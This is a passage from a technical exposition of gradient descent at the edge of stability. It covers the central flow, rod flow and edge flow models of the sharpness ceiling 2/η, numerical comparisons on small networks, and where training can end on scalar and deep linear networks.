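The solution is X₁₁ = 2.4 and X₂₂ = −0.8, but X₂₂ is a mean square and cannot be negative. The complementarity problem instead gives X₁₁ = 2 and X₂₂ = 0. The oscillation along the first eigenvector then holds the first eigenvalue at the ceiling. Gradient flow alone would raise the second eigenvalue at the rate 0.2, but the same oscillation lowers it at the rate 0.5, so it changes at the rate 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and drops below the ceiling.

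If gradient flow had pushed both eigenvalues up at a rate of 1, the solution would have been X₁₁ = X₂₂ = 4/3, with both eigenvalues at the ceiling. Cohen and colleagues report that this kind of solution applies at almost all times. The exceptions are isolated moments when an eigenvalue reaches or leaves the ceiling. At those moments, the critical subspace gains or loses a dimension, Σ can jump, and the path can have a corner.

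### When the solution is unique

The complementarity problem is equivalent to a minimisation. Let F = ∇⟨H, Σ⟩, which is the sum of the X_ijG_ij. Since ⟨X, B(X)⟩ = ‖F‖² and ⟨X, P⟩ = −∇L·F, the three conditions on X are the KKT conditions for minimising

¼‖F‖² + ∇L·F = ‖∇L + ½F‖² − ‖∇L‖²

over all X without negative eigenvalues. The velocity of the flow is −η(∇L + ½F), so the solution makes the flow as slow as any permitted oscillation can make it.

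The solution X is unique if different matrices X always produce different forces F. With one critical eigenvalue, this only requires ∇S to be nonzero. With k of them, the k(k + 1)/2 vectors G_ij must be linearly independent. Two critical eigenvalues give three vectors, so the worked example, which has only two weights, could never satisfy the condition in that case. A network has far more weights than this requires, and Cohen and colleagues found that the condition held throughout their experiments. If it holds everywhere, the flow itself exists and is unique, by a theorem Cornet proved in 1983. Where it fails, several matrices X may solve the problem, leaving the shape of the oscillation undetermined. They all give the same F, because the function being minimised is strictly convex in F, so the motion of the weights is still determined.

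To compute the flow, Cohen and colleagues move in small increments, typically a quarter of a gradient descent step. They choose Σ so that the conditions hold, to first order, at the end of each increment, because at the start Σ = 0 would always satisfy them. Each increment requires third derivatives of the loss for every pair of the k critical eigenvectors, so the amount of computation grows with k². This restricts the method to small networks.

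### Why the loss cannot rise along the flow

Let q = ∇L + ½F, so that the flow is dw/dt = −ηq. The last complementarity condition can be written as F·(½F + ∇L) = 0, so F is perpendicular to q. Hence

dL/dt = ∇L·dw/dt = −η(q − ½F)·q = −η‖q‖²

which is never positive. Since F and q are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖∇L‖² = ‖q‖² + ¼‖F‖²

Gradient flow at the same point would lower the loss at rate η‖∇L‖², which is at least η‖q‖². The ceiling therefore slows the decrease by ¼η‖F‖², or ηα²/β when only one eigenvalue is critical. At the origin of the worked example, α²/β and ‖∇L‖² are both 0.25, so the slowdown cancels the whole decrease and the constrained flow stops.

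The comparison applies to a single point. Gradient flow and the central flow separate after reaching the ceiling, so the inequality doesn't establish which will have the lower loss later.

### The loss that training reports

The loss that falls steadily is L(w̄), the loss at the average position. The training loss that people normally plot is measured at the actual weights, which are up on the valley walls. To second order, its average is

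L(w̄) + ½⟨H, Σ⟩ = L(w̄) + tr(Σ)/η

where tr(Σ), the trace, is the total mean square displacement. The two sides are equal because Σ lies in the critical subspace, where H multiplies every vector by 2/η. With one critical eigenvalue, this is the average of the coupling theorem's L(w†) + x²/η, which gave the exact loss on the worked example's final orbit. By the same method, Cohen and colleagues predict that the squared length of the gradient averages ‖∇L(w̄)‖² + 4tr(Σ)/η². This gives 400.25 for the orbit, whereas the true value is 400. The small error arises because this prediction expands the gradient only to first order.

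The training loss can therefore rise while gradient descent makes progress along the constrained path, if the oscillation is growing. In the worked example, the predicted training loss jumps from 0 to 10 when the flow reaches the ceiling, although L(w̄) has only fallen. Lowering η from 0.1 to 0.09 at that point would raise the ceiling to 22.2, the oscillation would die out, and the loss would fall to −0.25. Cohen and colleagues compare L(w̄) to the loss practitioners get by averaging the weights over recent steps, or by lowering the learning rate at the end of training.

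### The two roles of the learning rate

In the central flow, the learning rate η multiplies the velocity and also sets the sharpness ceiling, 2/η. It therefore controls how fast the weights move along their path and, by setting the size of the stable region, which path they follow. Until the path reaches the ceiling, η affects only the speed, which is why the sharpness curves of the 2021 runs coincided at first.

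A larger η moves the weights faster but confines them to a smaller region. Suppose the flow in the worked example starts on the valley floor at y = −1. With η = 0.1, it reaches a loss of 0 after about 14 steps and stops there. With η = 0.05, it needs about 28 steps to get there, but the higher sharpness ceiling of 40 lets it continue towards the unconstrained minimum of −0.25. Which effect is stronger depends on the loss function. In full-batch experiments, Cohen and colleagues found that larger learning rates usually trained faster, provided the run did not diverge.

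Their general version of the flow also covers learning rates that change during training. The sharpness must then follow a moving ceiling, which with one critical eigenvalue requires

σ² = (2/β)(α + 2η′/η³)

where η′ is the change in η per step. Raising the learning rate enlarges the oscillation, because the oscillation must now push the sharpness down as well as stop it from rising. Lowering η shrinks the oscillation, and σ² reaches zero when η′ = −½αη³. At the origin of the worked example this is −0.00025 per step, a cut of only 0.25%. The ceiling then rises by 0.05 per step, exactly as fast as the floor of the valley would raise the sharpness, and no oscillation is needed to hold it back.

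### What the derivation takes for granted

The derivation of the central flow is heuristic. Cohen and colleagues take the ceiling from experiments. They also assume that the oscillation is much faster than any change in w̄ or the critical subspace, that terms above third order in the loss don't matter, and that the weights are displaced only within the critical subspace. The last assumption is not strictly true even in the simplest case, because the sharpness can fluctuate only if the weights also move back and forth along ∇S.

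The derivation also leaves "average" undefined. It requires averaging to be linear, to leave constants unchanged, and to cover enough steps that the sharpness at the averaged weights is exactly 2/η. The right number of steps depends on the length of a cycle, which depends on how small the oscillation was when the sharpness crossed the ceiling.

Berthier defines the average precisely by separating three timescales of gradient descent on g + εh, the steep valley with a weakly sloping floor described earlier. The flow is justified by shrinking ε with η fixed, which keeps the ceiling in place. Letting η shrink to zero, as in the usual derivation of gradient flow, would raise the ceiling out of reach. Shrinking ε is equivalent to making the valley steeper and the learning rate smaller at the same time, because gradient descent on g + εh with learning rate η takes the same steps as gradient descent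 on g/ε + h with learning rate εη.

The weights jump across the valley at every step. A self-stabilisation cycle takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the floor on the order of 1/ε. If ε is 0.0001, these are roughly 100 and 10,000 steps. The method of multiple scales, a standard tool of applied mathematics, treats the three as separate time variables. Take the case with one steep direction, let x be the position across the valley and y the position along its floor, and expand them as

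x = √ε x₁ + ε x₂ + … and y = y₀ + √ε y₁ + …

Substituting these into the gradient descent update and collecting equal powers of ε gives a series of simpler equations. At order √ε, each step multiplies x₁ by 1 − ηS. So x₁ decays to zero below the ceiling, and at the ceiling it changes sign at every step while keeping its size, a₁.

At order ε, the equation for x₂ contains a term that also changes sign at every step. Such a term would drive x₂ in resonance, like someone pushing a swing at the right moments, and x₂ would grow in proportion to the number of steps. The supposedly small correction would eventually be as large as the main term. The method rules this out by requiring the resonant part to vanish, and this requirement yields the equation for the slow growth and decay of a₁ during a self-stabilisation cycle. Applying the same rule to y gives the movement along the floor, with t₃ = εk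 as the slow time after k steps:

∂y₀/∂t₃ = −η(∇h + ½σ²∇S)

This is the central flow, and σ² is the average of a₁² over one cycle, with the slow time held fixed.

Two of the three conditions on Σ now follow from the calculation, because oscillations outside the critical subspace die out and an average of squares cannot be negative. The third, that the path stays below the ceiling, is still an assumption. Berthier also assumes that the valley floor is straight. When several eigenvalues are critical, the oscillation never settles into a steady state, so it isn't obvious that the average of its covariance exists, and Berthier assumes that it does.

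Regis and Chewi tested this last point on a small network with two critical eigenvalues. Their rod model represents the oscillation at any moment by a single vector, so its covariance matrix has rank one, while the central flow's Σ has rank two. They averaged the rod's matrix over longer and longer windows and measured how evenly it was spread over the two directions, on a scale from 1 (a single direction) to 2 (both equally). This measure rose from 1 to 1.67 for a window of 250 steps, compared with 1.70 for Σ. A normalised distance between the two matrices fell from 0.69 to 0.06. The vector turned back and forth within the critical subspace, so the time-averaged matrix covered both directions.

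Berthier describes the results as "conjectures with strong supporting evidence", because the method of multiple scales doesn't bound the error. Damian and colleagues' theorem bounds it, but only for a fixed number of self-stabilisation cycles. In that time, the weights in Berthier's setting move only about √ε along the valley floor. Making Berthier's result rigorous would require bounding the error over about 1/√ε cycles and proving that the path respects the ceiling.

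## How closely does real training follow the constrained path?

The derivation of the central flow does not bound the flow's error, so most of the evidence that training follows the constrained path is numerical. The basic test runs gradient descent and the constrained path from the same starting weights and measures how far apart they drift. The constrained path is never corrected to match the real run, so errors can build up over thousands of steps.

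### One eigenvalue at the ceiling

Damian and colleagues ran this test in three main settings, all with mean squared error. Two used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, one with a three-layer fully connected network of width 200 and the other with a three-layer convolutional network. The third used a two-layer transformer to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST2 dataset). They trained each network by gradient descent until it became unstable, and from then on computed gradient flow and the constrained path alongside it. No formula gives the nearest point of their set M, so they approximated each projection by three small corrections, recomputing the sharpness and top eigenvector each time.

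Gradient flow moved away from gradient descent at a steady rate. The constrained path stayed close throughout, and its distance from gradient descent settled at δ, the balance amplitude of the self-stabilisation cycle. If the constrained path had headed in a slightly wrong direction, this distance would have kept growing. The theory predicts the remaining distance, because gradient descent is on the valley wall while the constrained path is on the floor. In the worked example, the final orbit at (±1, 0) is also δ = 1 away from the constrained minimum at the origin.

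The runs stopped before a second eigenvalue became unstable, so they cover only the early part of the edge of stability. For the convolutional network, the comparison lasted a few hundred steps at η = 0.02 and a couple of thousand at η = 0.002.

### Several eigenvalues at the ceiling

The central flow allows any number of critical eigenvalues, so Cohen and colleagues could continue the comparison past this point. They trained a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10. They also trained an LSTM (a recurrent network), a transformer and Mamba (a sequence model without attention) on the artificial task of sorting sequences. They used both mean squared error and cross-entropy for each architecture, and ran gradient descent, the central flow and gradient flow from the same initial weights.

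Gradient descent generally stayed close to the central flow, and was much closer to it than to gradient flow. The network's predictions under the central flow also generally matched those under gradient descent, while its predictions under gradient flow differed.

Cohen and colleagues' running example is a vision transformer trained at η = 0.01 with mean squared error. Its sharpness reached the ceiling of 200 at about step 2,900, and a second eigenvalue followed at about step 3,600. Later, with three eigenvalues at the ceiling, they measured how far gradient descent was from the central flow along each eigenvector of Σ. The individual displacements looked erratic, but their squares, smoothed over time, closely followed the three variances the flow predicted. The flow also closely predicted the average training loss and the average squared gradient length.

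Predicting gradient descent's path better than gradient flow does is only weak evidence for the theory. Gradient flow leaves the stable region, so many paths that stay at the sharpness ceiling might come closer to gradient descent. The variance of the oscillation is a stricter test. If the oscillation pushed the weights with a different strength or direction than the theory assumes, the variance needed to hold the sharpness at 2/η would generally differ from the prediction.

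Cohen and colleagues also tried a known correction to gradient flow, which accounts for finite steps by adding a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. It brought gradient flow slightly closer to gradient descent while training was stable, but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the gap between them arises. There is also no full explanation for why the two stay close before sharpness reaches the ceiling. Existing bounds on the distance between them grow exponentially with time, at a rate that depends on the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian, but the actual distance is far smaller.

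### Where the tracking breaks down

The central flow becomes less accurate as the learning rate rises, as Cohen and colleagues showed with a convolutional network at three learning rates. At larger learning rates, the distance between gradient descent and the flow grew faster, and the network's output on a test image became visibly different from the flow's prediction, though the loss curves still agreed. At very large learning rates, gradient descent sometimes diverges partway through training, even after a stable start, but the central flow never does. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a corrected flow could follow such runs or whether the runs are too chaotic for any flow.

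Another cause of error is the shape of the loss across the valley. The theory keeps terms up to third order, and if higher-order terms matter, the flow predicts the wrong Σ and the error accumulates. A loss with a single weight shows how badly this can go:

L(w) = ½·21w² − ¼w⁴

This loss has sharpness 21 − 3w² and a minimum at w = 0, where the sharpness is 21. With η = 0.1, the ceiling is 20. The slope at w = 1 is 20, so gradient descent from there steps to −1, then alternates between the two points forever. Runs that start nearby approach the same orbit. The average of the two points is 0, where the sharpness is above the ceiling. The constrained path from w = 1 moves towards 0 but stops at about 0.58, where the sharpness reaches 20.

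The constrained account fails here because the oscillation itself takes the weights to places with lower curvature, so their average position doesn't have to move to a flatter region. In the valley example, by contrast, the curvature across the valley depends on y, so the oscillation can lower it only by moving the weights along the floor.

Regis and Chewi found a similar error on the two-weight loss √(1 + x²y²). The central flow ran between the iterates and their average instead of following the average.

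Damian and colleagues found that higher-order terms mattered in a ResNet-18 and with logistic loss. Along the top eigenvector, the loss usually grew more slowly than a parabola when training first became unstable, and faster than one later. Their generalised equations matched gradient descent in every setting they tried.

Activation functions with kinks also make the central flow less accurate. When Cohen and colleagues gradually changed a network's activation from GeLU, which is smooth, to ReLU, the flow's errors grew in both the weights and the outputs. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values, often causes the same problem. The flow uses derivatives at the average position, which don't capture kinks that the oscillation crosses.

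Very large spikes, for example in the length of the gradient, can also make gradient descent leave the predicted path. Cohen and colleagues suspect that this is connected to the problem at large learning rates.

Spikes and higher-order errors were more common with cross-entropy than with mean squared error, and Cohen and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation. Part of the reason may be that cross-entropy adds higher-order terms to those that come from the network. Mean squared error adds none because it is exactly quadratic in the network's outputs.

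All these tests used small networks because the central flow takes so much computation. Cohen and colleagues expect it to work at larger scales, since the edge of stability looks much the same on larger datasets such as ImageNet. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence from those datasets covers only the sharpness, not the path. Averaging the weights over recent steps can estimate the smoothed path of a large run with little extra computation, but it doesn't provide an independent prediction to compare with that path.

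### Is the ceiling hard?

The central flow never takes the sharpness above 2/η, but gradient descent regularly does, as in the run tabulated for the worked example.

In Marion's experiments, the sharpness settled somewhat above the ceiling of 2/η once several eigenvalues of the Hessian had reached it. Marion suspects that this excess does not noticeably affect the loss curve or the kind of solution that training favours.

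The answer also depends on where one measures the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues measured it at points between successive iterates, which gives slightly cleaner curves than measuring at the iterates themselves. The choice makes little difference in the worked example. But in the one-weight example above, the sharpness is 21 at the midpoint and 18 at both iterates, so only the midpoint violates the constraint.

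So feedback returns the sharpness to 2/η, but the sharpness can stay above that level for many steps at a time. A model of these excursions must track how the oscillation grows and shrinks over time. The central flow can't describe them because it sets the oscillation's size from the current weights alone.

### Rod flow

Regis and Chewi proposed such a model, rod flow, in February 2026. They treat two successive iterates as the ends of a rod, w̄ + v and w̄ − v. The gradient descent update then gives, without any approximation,

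w̄(t+1) − w̄(t) = −½η[∇L(w̄ + v) + ∇L(w̄ − v)]

The midpoint w̄ moves smoothly, so a differential equation can describe it. The half-difference v reverses direction at nearly every step, so a differential equation cannot follow it directly. The matrix vvᵀ is the same for v and −v, and Regis and Chewi therefore modelled this matrix instead. Let R be its smooth counterpart, and let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients at the two ends of the rod. With one unit of time per step,

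dR/dt = ¼η²(g₊g₊ᵀ + g₋g₋ᵀ) − 2R

The top eigenvector of R gives the direction of the rod, and the corresponding eigenvalue gives its squared half-length.

On the quadratic ½Sx², with the midpoint at zero, this becomes dR/dt = (½η²S² − 2)R. The rod grows if S is above 2/η and shrinks if S is below it.

Regis and Chewi compared rod flow with the central flow on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer. Rod flow was more accurate on the convolutional network and somewhat less accurate on the other two. Both flows were orders of magnitude closer to gradient descent than gradient flow was. But they started all the flows only after gradient descent had settled into steady oscillations at the edge of stability, because the onset was too turbulent.

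Marion later showed that rod flow fails if it starts before the onset. On a small fully connected network, the sharpness under rod flow rose straight past 2/η, as it does under gradient flow. The worked example shows why. Before the oscillation grows, gradient descent moves almost entirely along the valley floor. Near the origin, with η = 0.1, each step is about 0.05 long, so the rod lies along the floor with a half-length of 0.025. The loss has no slope across the valley at either end of the rod, so nothing in the equations makes the rod grow in that direction, even when the valley is too narrow for gradient descent to be stable.

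### Two ways to include the onset

Marion's edge flow avoids the problem by giving the oscillation its own direction u and half-length x. The half-length grows whenever the sharpness exceeds 2/η, as described earlier. The direction follows

du/dt = 2(H − (uᵀHu)I)u

which turns u towards the top eigenvector of the Hessian. In the computer version, each update multiplies u by the Hessian and rescales the result to length one. This is the power method, a standard way to find a top eigenvector.

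In November 2026, Regis and Chewi corrected rod flow itself. They derived the new version from Litman's edge coupling, by moving downhill in w̄ and uphill in v. The midpoint equation keeps its form, and v now follows

dv/dt = ½η[∇L(w̄ + v) − ∇L(w̄ − v)] − 2v

The subtraction cancels the average gradient, which drives the drift along the floor, and leaves only the oscillation. For small v, the right side is approximately (ηH − 2I)v. The component of v along each eigenvector of H therefore grows if the eigenvalue is above 2/η and decays if it is below.

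If the oscillation decays too far, the correction is delayed, so both models need a lower limit on the oscillation's size. Regis and Chewi found that rounding in 32-bit arithmetic adds noise of about 10⁻⁸ to the oscillation in gradient descent, and they needed a similar limit in rod flow to match the timing of the first cycle. The timing of a run's first overshoot of the ceiling therefore depends partly on the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

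On the worked example, the corrected rod flow and edge flow give the same equations. With η = 0.1, time in steps and x for the half-length of the oscillation, they are

dx/dt = 0.1xy and dy/dt = 0.05(1 − x² − y)

Near x = 1, y = 0, the solutions spiral inwards, circling about once every 65 steps, and deviations shrink by about 2.5% per step. For gradient descent, the figures were about 63 steps and 2%. Both models give nearly the right period but damp the oscillation slightly too fast, because they omit the small outward push from taking finite steps.

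Marion used edge flow to study this effect of finite steps on a small fully connected network. When the oscillation grows quickly, its midpoint has to turn sharply towards flatter weights. Dividing each edge flow step into eight parts suppressed the loss spikes at the onset, and self-stabilisation continued as before. At η = 0.4, gradient descent and undivided edge flow both diverged within a few steps, while edge flow with four parts per step trained stably but diverged at around η = 0.5. This suggests that some of the spikes and divergences at large learning rates occur because the steps are too long to follow the turn, a problem that a continuous path avoids.

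### Accuracy and cost

In November, Regis and Chewi compared the corrected rod flow, the central flow, edge flow and the mean–fluctuation model of Chodron de Courcel (2026), another continuous-time model of gradient descent at the edge of stability. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, each with between about 31,000 and 157,000 weights, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with mean squared error. For the first two networks, they ran the flows from 1,000 steps before the sharpness reached the ceiling to 3,000 steps after. For the vision transformer, they ran them from 500 steps before to 1,500 steps after.

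All four models kept the sharpness at or around 2/η and stayed more than ten times closer to the midpoints of gradient descent than gradient flow did. On the fully connected and convolutional networks, rod flow was three to four times closer than the next-best model. On the vision transformer, the four models' distances were within a factor of two of each other, and the central flow was slightly closer than the rest.

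In a longer run on the fully connected network, the errors of rod flow and the central flow rose about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the ceiling, and about twofold when a third did. Both flows still stayed more than ten times closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. The constrained path is therefore still a good approximation when several eigenvalues are at the ceiling, but it is much less precise than in the single-eigenvalue runs of Damian and colleagues.

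Marion compared edge flow with the central flow on a convolutional network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes. The two flows stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent, so they probably share much of their error. One possible source of this shared error is the effect of finite steps in directions that do not oscillate, which both flows omit. Edge flow also tracked gradient descent in the five other combinations of architecture and loss that Marion tried, three of which used cross-entropy.

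The models differ more clearly in the computation they need:

| Model | How the oscillation is determined | Sharpness at the onset | Main work per increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central flow | matrix Σ from a complementarity problem | stops at 2/η | top eigenvectors, third derivatives and the complementarity problem |
| Rod flow, February 2026 | differential equation for the matrix R | rises past 2/η | gradients, Hessian–vector products and an orthogonalisation |
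| Rod flow, November 2026 | differential equation for the vector v | overshoots, then fluctuates around 2/η | two gradients |
| Edge flow | differential equations for u and x | overshoots, then fluctuates around 2/η | two gradients and one Hessian–vector product |

A Hessian–vector product takes about as much computation as a gradient, so edge flow at its coarsest setting takes about three times as much as gradient descent. Marion's main experiments used eight increments per step, which raises this to about 24 times. Regis and Chewi used four increments per step, so the corrected rod flow needed eight gradients for each one used by gradient descent. These models could be run on much larger networks than the central flow can, but the published tests are still small.

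### The constraint describes only the slow motion

Regis and Chewi showed in November that rod flow and the central flow describe the same process at different levels of detail, although rod flow has a moving oscillation and the central flow has a constraint. Rod flow averages over only the fastest of Berthier's three timescales, the jump across the valley at every step. The central flow also averages over the self-stabilisation cycle.

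With one critical eigenvalue, this follows from the cycle averages in the previous section, since the squared half-length of the rod averages to σ².

With two critical eigenvalues, the rod covers both directions by turning back and forth, as it did in the averaging test described in the previous section. Let θ be its angle from the sharper of the two eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues are λ₁ > λ₂. To leading order,

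dθ/dt = −½η(λ₁ − λ₂) sin 2θ

The rod turns towards the sharper direction, and faster when the gap between the eigenvalues is larger. The oscillation then lowers the curvature in that direction. Once the other eigenvalue is larger, the rod starts to turn back. With η = 0.05 the ceiling is 40, and if the eigenvalues differ by 1, the rod turns by at most 0.025 radians per step. Regis and Chewi measured the turning rate in the fully connected network, and it agreed well with the predicted rate.

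The 250-step window in the averaging test spans roughly two self-stabilisation cycles. The constraint S(w) ≤ 2/η therefore describes the average position over a few hundred steps of that run, and the sharpness at individual steps can exceed 2/η.

The averaging argument also requires α and β to stay nearly constant over a cycle, and higher-order terms in the loss to be small. Rod flow doesn't need the higher-order terms to be small, because it uses the real gradients at both ends of the rod. On the one-weight loss above, it has a steady state with its midpoint at 0 and a half-length of 1, exactly as in gradient descent. Averaging it over time leaves the midpoint at 0, whereas the constrained path stops at 0.58. So rod flow and the central flow can differ in where training ends up, as well as in the path it takes.

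The central flow averages out the cycles, so it cannot predict whether they will cause training to diverge. The run that diverged on Berthier's loss is an example.

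## Where can training end?

Gradient descent can stop only where the gradient of the loss is zero, because anywhere else the next step moves the weights. The KKT conditions also hold at some points where the gradient is not zero but reducing the loss further would push sharpness above the ceiling. So gradient descent can stop at some solutions of the constrained problem but can only oscillate around others.

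### End points that the constraint allows

An interior minimum has sharpness below 2/η. The multiplier μ is zero there, small displacements do not grow in any direction, and gradient descent converges as classical theory predicts.

An edge minimum also has a zero gradient and μ = 0, but its sharpness is exactly 2/η. If the loss had a single minimum, that minimum would have this sharpness only by coincidence. But a network with more weights than it needs to fit its data usually has a continuous family of zero-loss minima whose sharpness varies. A path that follows the boundary of the stable region as the loss falls can therefore reach this family at a point where the sharpness is 2/η.

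At a pinned point, −∇L = μ∇S with μ > 0, so the loss would fall further if the sharpness could rise. The gradient is nonzero, and the average position stays fixed only because an oscillation in the weights cancels the gradient's effect. According to the central flow, the squared amplitude of this oscillation is 2μ. The valley example ends at a pinned point when η = 0.1, and the weights keep alternating until someone lowers the learning rate.

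A saddle inside the stable region also satisfies the KKT conditions, but gradient descent leaves it from almost every starting point.

Sharpness often exceeds the ceiling during training, but training almost never converges to a minimum above it. At a minimum with sharpness above 2/η, each step enlarges any small displacement along the top eigenvector, so a run can end there only if it lands in exactly the right place. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, prove this for the loss ½(u·v − c)², where u and v are vectors of weights and c is the target. The starting points that lead to a minimum above the ceiling have measure zero, so a random start has zero probability of being one. This rule does not cover oscillations that never stop. In the one-weight example of the previous section, the midpoint of the final orbit had a sharpness above 2/η.

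### A loss with a curve of minima

The scalar network of depth two shows how much the ceiling leaves open. With weights x and y, its loss is

L(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)²

The minima are the points on the two branches of the curve xy = 1. At a minimum, the Hessian has y² and x² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 0 and x² + y². The sharpness is therefore x² + y², which equals (x − y)² + 2. Its smallest value is 2, reached only at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

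With η = 0.5, the ceiling is 4, and the feasible minima with positive x are those with x between about 0.52 and 1.93. With η = 1, only the two flattest minima are feasible, and their sharpness equals the ceiling. With η above 1, no minimum is feasible.

Gradient flow changes x² and y² at the same rate, so the imbalance x² − y² stays constant. If the path reaches a minimum, the sharpness there is √((x² − y²)² + 4). For any start with an imbalance of 4, that is √20, or about 4.47, which is too sharp for gradient descent with η = 0.5.

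Gradient descent does not keep the imbalance constant. A single step multiplies it by

1 − η²(xy − 1)²

The imbalance shrinks whenever the error xy − 1 is not zero, provided that the error is not too large. Starting from (2, 0) with η = 0.5, the run goes as follows:

| Step | x | y | Loss | Sharpness gradient flow would reach from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.61 |
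| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.0078 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 1.453 | 0.656 | 0.0011 | 2.61 |
| limit | 1.465 | 0.683 | 0 | 2.61 |

The run ends at an interior minimum, with a sharpness far below the ceiling of 4. A run with a gentler start ends closer to the ceiling. If it begins with an imbalance of 4 and xy = 1.01, close to the minimum with sharpness 4.47, it ends at a sharpness of 3.52, about as far below the ceiling as the nearby minimum is above it.

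This near-symmetry follows from the equations for a self-stabilisation cycle. On the curve of minima ∇L is zero, so α, the upward push on the sharpness, is zero as well. With X for the size of the oscillation and Y for the excess sharpness, the equations become

dX/dt = XY and dY/dt = −½βX²

and the quantity Y² + ½βX² stays constant. A run that starts with an excess Y and almost no oscillation therefore ends with an excess of about −Y. Nothing pushes the sharpness back up to the ceiling afterwards. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, found the same pattern for (1 − xy)². Every second iterate moves along part of an ellipse, and sharper starting points near the threshold lead to flatter minima.

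The constrained path predicts gradient descent poorly in this model. From (1.9, 0), where the sharpness is 3.87, projected gradient flow meets the boundary and follows it to the minimum at about (1.93, 0.52), where the sharpness is 4. Gradient descent from the same point ends where the sharpness is 2.80. The loss depends only on the product xy, so it can fall only along the direction in which the weights oscillate, and the model lacks the slow progress along a valley floor that the constrained path describes.

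Chen and Bruna (2023), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, reach a similar conclusion about M, the smaller set that Damian and colleagues use. For η below 1 and positive weights, M is the part of the curve of minima with x + y below √(2 + 2/η). When training starts near a sharp minimum, the nearest point of M is at first always an endpoint, so the reference path stays there while the weights move quickly towards flatter minima.

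### Why deeper models end closer to 2/η

Zhu and colleagues traced the difference to a single term. They studied a scalar network with four layers whose weights are equal in pairs, so its output is x²y². Let b be the error xy − 1, and let a be the position along the curve of minima, measured so that a is zero where the sharpness is exactly 2/η and positive where it is higher. Over two steps, a falls by an amount proportional to b² in both models, while b changes approximately as follows:

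depth two: b → b + 4√2·√η·ab

depth four: b → b + 8√η·ab − 16b³

In the two-layer model, the oscillation grows as long as a is positive, so it is largest when the sharpness crosses the ceiling, and it carries the weights well past that point. In the four-layer model, the cubic term stops the growth once b² is about ½√η·a. This limit shrinks as a does, so the oscillation has almost died out by the time the sharpness reaches 2/η.

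Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a sizeable region of starting points, the final sharpness of the four-layer model lies between 2/η − 20η/3 and 2/η. At η = 0.01 that range would be 199.93 to 200, but the proof requires an extremely small learning rate, below 10⁻¹² according to Kreisler and colleagues.

*Product-Stability* generalises the result to losses of the form l(xy). What matters is the sign of

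P = 3(l‴)² − l″l⁗

at the minimum of l, where the primes count derivatives. If P is positive, η is small enough, and training starts near a minimum whose sharpness is moderately above 2/η, the final sharpness is

2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/P

plus a smaller correction. For the four-layer model, this gives 2/η − η/2, which is inside the range Zhu and colleagues proved. For the plain squared loss l(z) = ½(z − 1)², the third and fourth derivatives are zero, so P is zero and the theorem does not apply. The starting sharpness must also exceed 2/η by a minimum margin. If it starts too close to the ceiling, the oscillation has no time to settle into the balance described above.

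Kreisler and colleagues prove a result for scalar networks of every depth, without requiring a tiny learning rate. They track the sharpness that gradient flow would reach from the current weights, shown in the last column of the table. If training starts in a suitable set, where this value is at most √2 times the ceiling, no step of gradient descent raises it. For depth two, this follows from the shrinking imbalance. Their convergence result, described earlier, then keeps the final sharpness close to the ceiling, but only if the loss is already small when the value drops below 2/η. In the run from (2, 0), the loss was still large at that point, and the final sharpness was well below the ceiling.

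They also tested this beyond scalar networks. In 100 runs of a regression model whose coefficients are differences of squared weights, the value hardly ever rose, and no single step raised it by more than about 0.1% of 2/η. They then trained a fully connected network, a VGG11 and a ResNet20 on 100 to 1,000 images, computing the value every 100 steps. In all three, it fell to roughly 2/η, with an occasional slight rise early on, while the measured sharpness approached 2/η from below.

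Even in the depth-two model, a learning rate close to the limit for convergence makes the end point unpredictable. For ½(xy − 1)² and almost every starting point, Liang and Montúfar show that gradient descent converges exactly when η is below both 1 and

8 / (s + √(s² − 16(xy − 1))), with s = x² + y²

at the starting weights. From (2, 0) the limit is about 0.83. Near this limit, arbitrarily small changes to the starting point can lead to any final sharpness between that of the flattest minimum and 2/η, and each part of this range has a positive probability under random perturbations. The ceiling still holds in this chaotic regime, but it is the only prediction about the final sharpness that survives.

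### When no minimum is feasible

If η is above 1, every minimum of ½(xy − 1)² violates the sharpness constraint, but other points satisfy it, so the constrained problem still has a solution. For positive weights, the solution lies on the line x = y, where the sharpness near the minimum is 3x² − 1. Setting this equal to the ceiling, 2/η, gives x² = (1 + 2/η)/3. With η = 1.05, the ceiling is about 1.905, and the solution is x = y = 0.984, with a loss of 0.0005. The multiplier is (1 − x²)/3, about 0.0106, so this is a pinned point.

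Gradient descent ends up alternating between two points on the same line. If p and q are the two values of x, substituting them into the update gives

pq = 1/η and p² + q² = 1 + 1/η

For η = 1.05 they are about 0.873 and 1.091, with a midpoint of 0.982, close to the constrained solution. The loss alternates between 0.028 and 0.018 indefinitely.

The squared distance from each point to the midpoint is 0.0238, while 2μ is 0.0212. Their ratio is exactly 9/8 for every η above 1, so the relative error does not disappear as η approaches 1. On this line the weights oscillate along the direction in which the sharpness changes, and the fourth derivative of the loss, which the central flow omits, matters as much as the third.

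Chen and Bruna prove that for η between 1 and about 1.12, gradient descent converges to this orbit from almost every unbalanced start, provided x and y stay positive. The difference between x and y decays to zero. The orbit stops attracting nearby points on the line once η reaches √5 − 1, or about 1.24. This agrees with their experiments on factorising matrices, where a cycle of four points replaced the two-point orbit at the equivalent of η = 1.23 and the motion became chaotic above 1.28.

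In deeper networks, all minima become infeasible at a lower learning rate. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, analyse a product of D weight matrices that has to equal a target matrix. The flattest minimum is the balanced one, where the layers have equal singular values, and its sharpness is

D·σ^(2 − 2/D)

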